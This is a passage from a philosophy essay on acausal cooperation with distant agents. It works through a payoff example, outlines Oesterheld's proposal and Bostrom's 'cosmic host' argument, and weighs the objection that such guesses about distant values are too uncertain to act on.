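Suppose the explorers can use some spare material in a way worth 10 to them and nothing to a distant group, or in a way worth 8 to them and 6 to the group. The group faces the same choice in reverse. If both are selfish, each gets 10, and if both are considerate, each gets 14. Let $d$ be how much more likely the group is to be considerate if the explorers are. Being considerate costs them 2 and raises what they can expect from the group by $6d$, so it is better when

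$$6d > 2, \quad\text{that is, when } d > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Many decision theorists reject the calculation because they hold that a choice should depend only on what it causes, and the explorers' choice has no effect in the distant group's region. On that view, the explorers should be selfish whatever $d$ is, unless they care about the group's values for their own sake.

Those who accept the calculation still need to know what the distant agents value. Oesterheld thinks they can infer some of this, because the argument involves only agents who reason in this way, and only their values about what happens far away. Evolution may also favour some values over others in many places. He therefore recommends studying what such agents are likely to want, and acting on a compromise between their values and our own.

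In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) thinks there may well be a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might include alien civilisations, superintelligent machines or gods. If it exists, it may have norms, and Bostrom argues that humans have moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligent AI that would respect them. Humans would be newcomers, and insisting that their values must win everywhere could be arrogant. He recommends humility, partly because a superintelligence might understand the norms much better than its makers do.

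The obvious objection is that these guesses are too uncertain to guide action. The explorers can't work out what the machine in front of them wants, and nobody has observed the host. The host might want empty planets left alone or filled with life. The argument gives no guidance if the two are equally plausible, or if nobody can say how plausible they are.

A mistake can also do harm. In the example with the spare material, suppose that each side guesses the other's values correctly with probability $v$, and that a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good. Being considerate is then worthwhile only when

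$$6d\,(2v - 1) > 2$$

If $d$ is 0.5, the guesses have to be right more than five times in six, and nobody has enough evidence about the values of beings in another galaxy to guess that accurately.

I think the objection succeeds against detailed advice, such as filling a planet with whatever distant minds are supposed to enjoy. It is weaker against advice that depends only on instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals would mostly prefer others not to attack them or destroy resources they could use. The explorers could therefore take only the heat they need and leave the rest of the rock as they found it.
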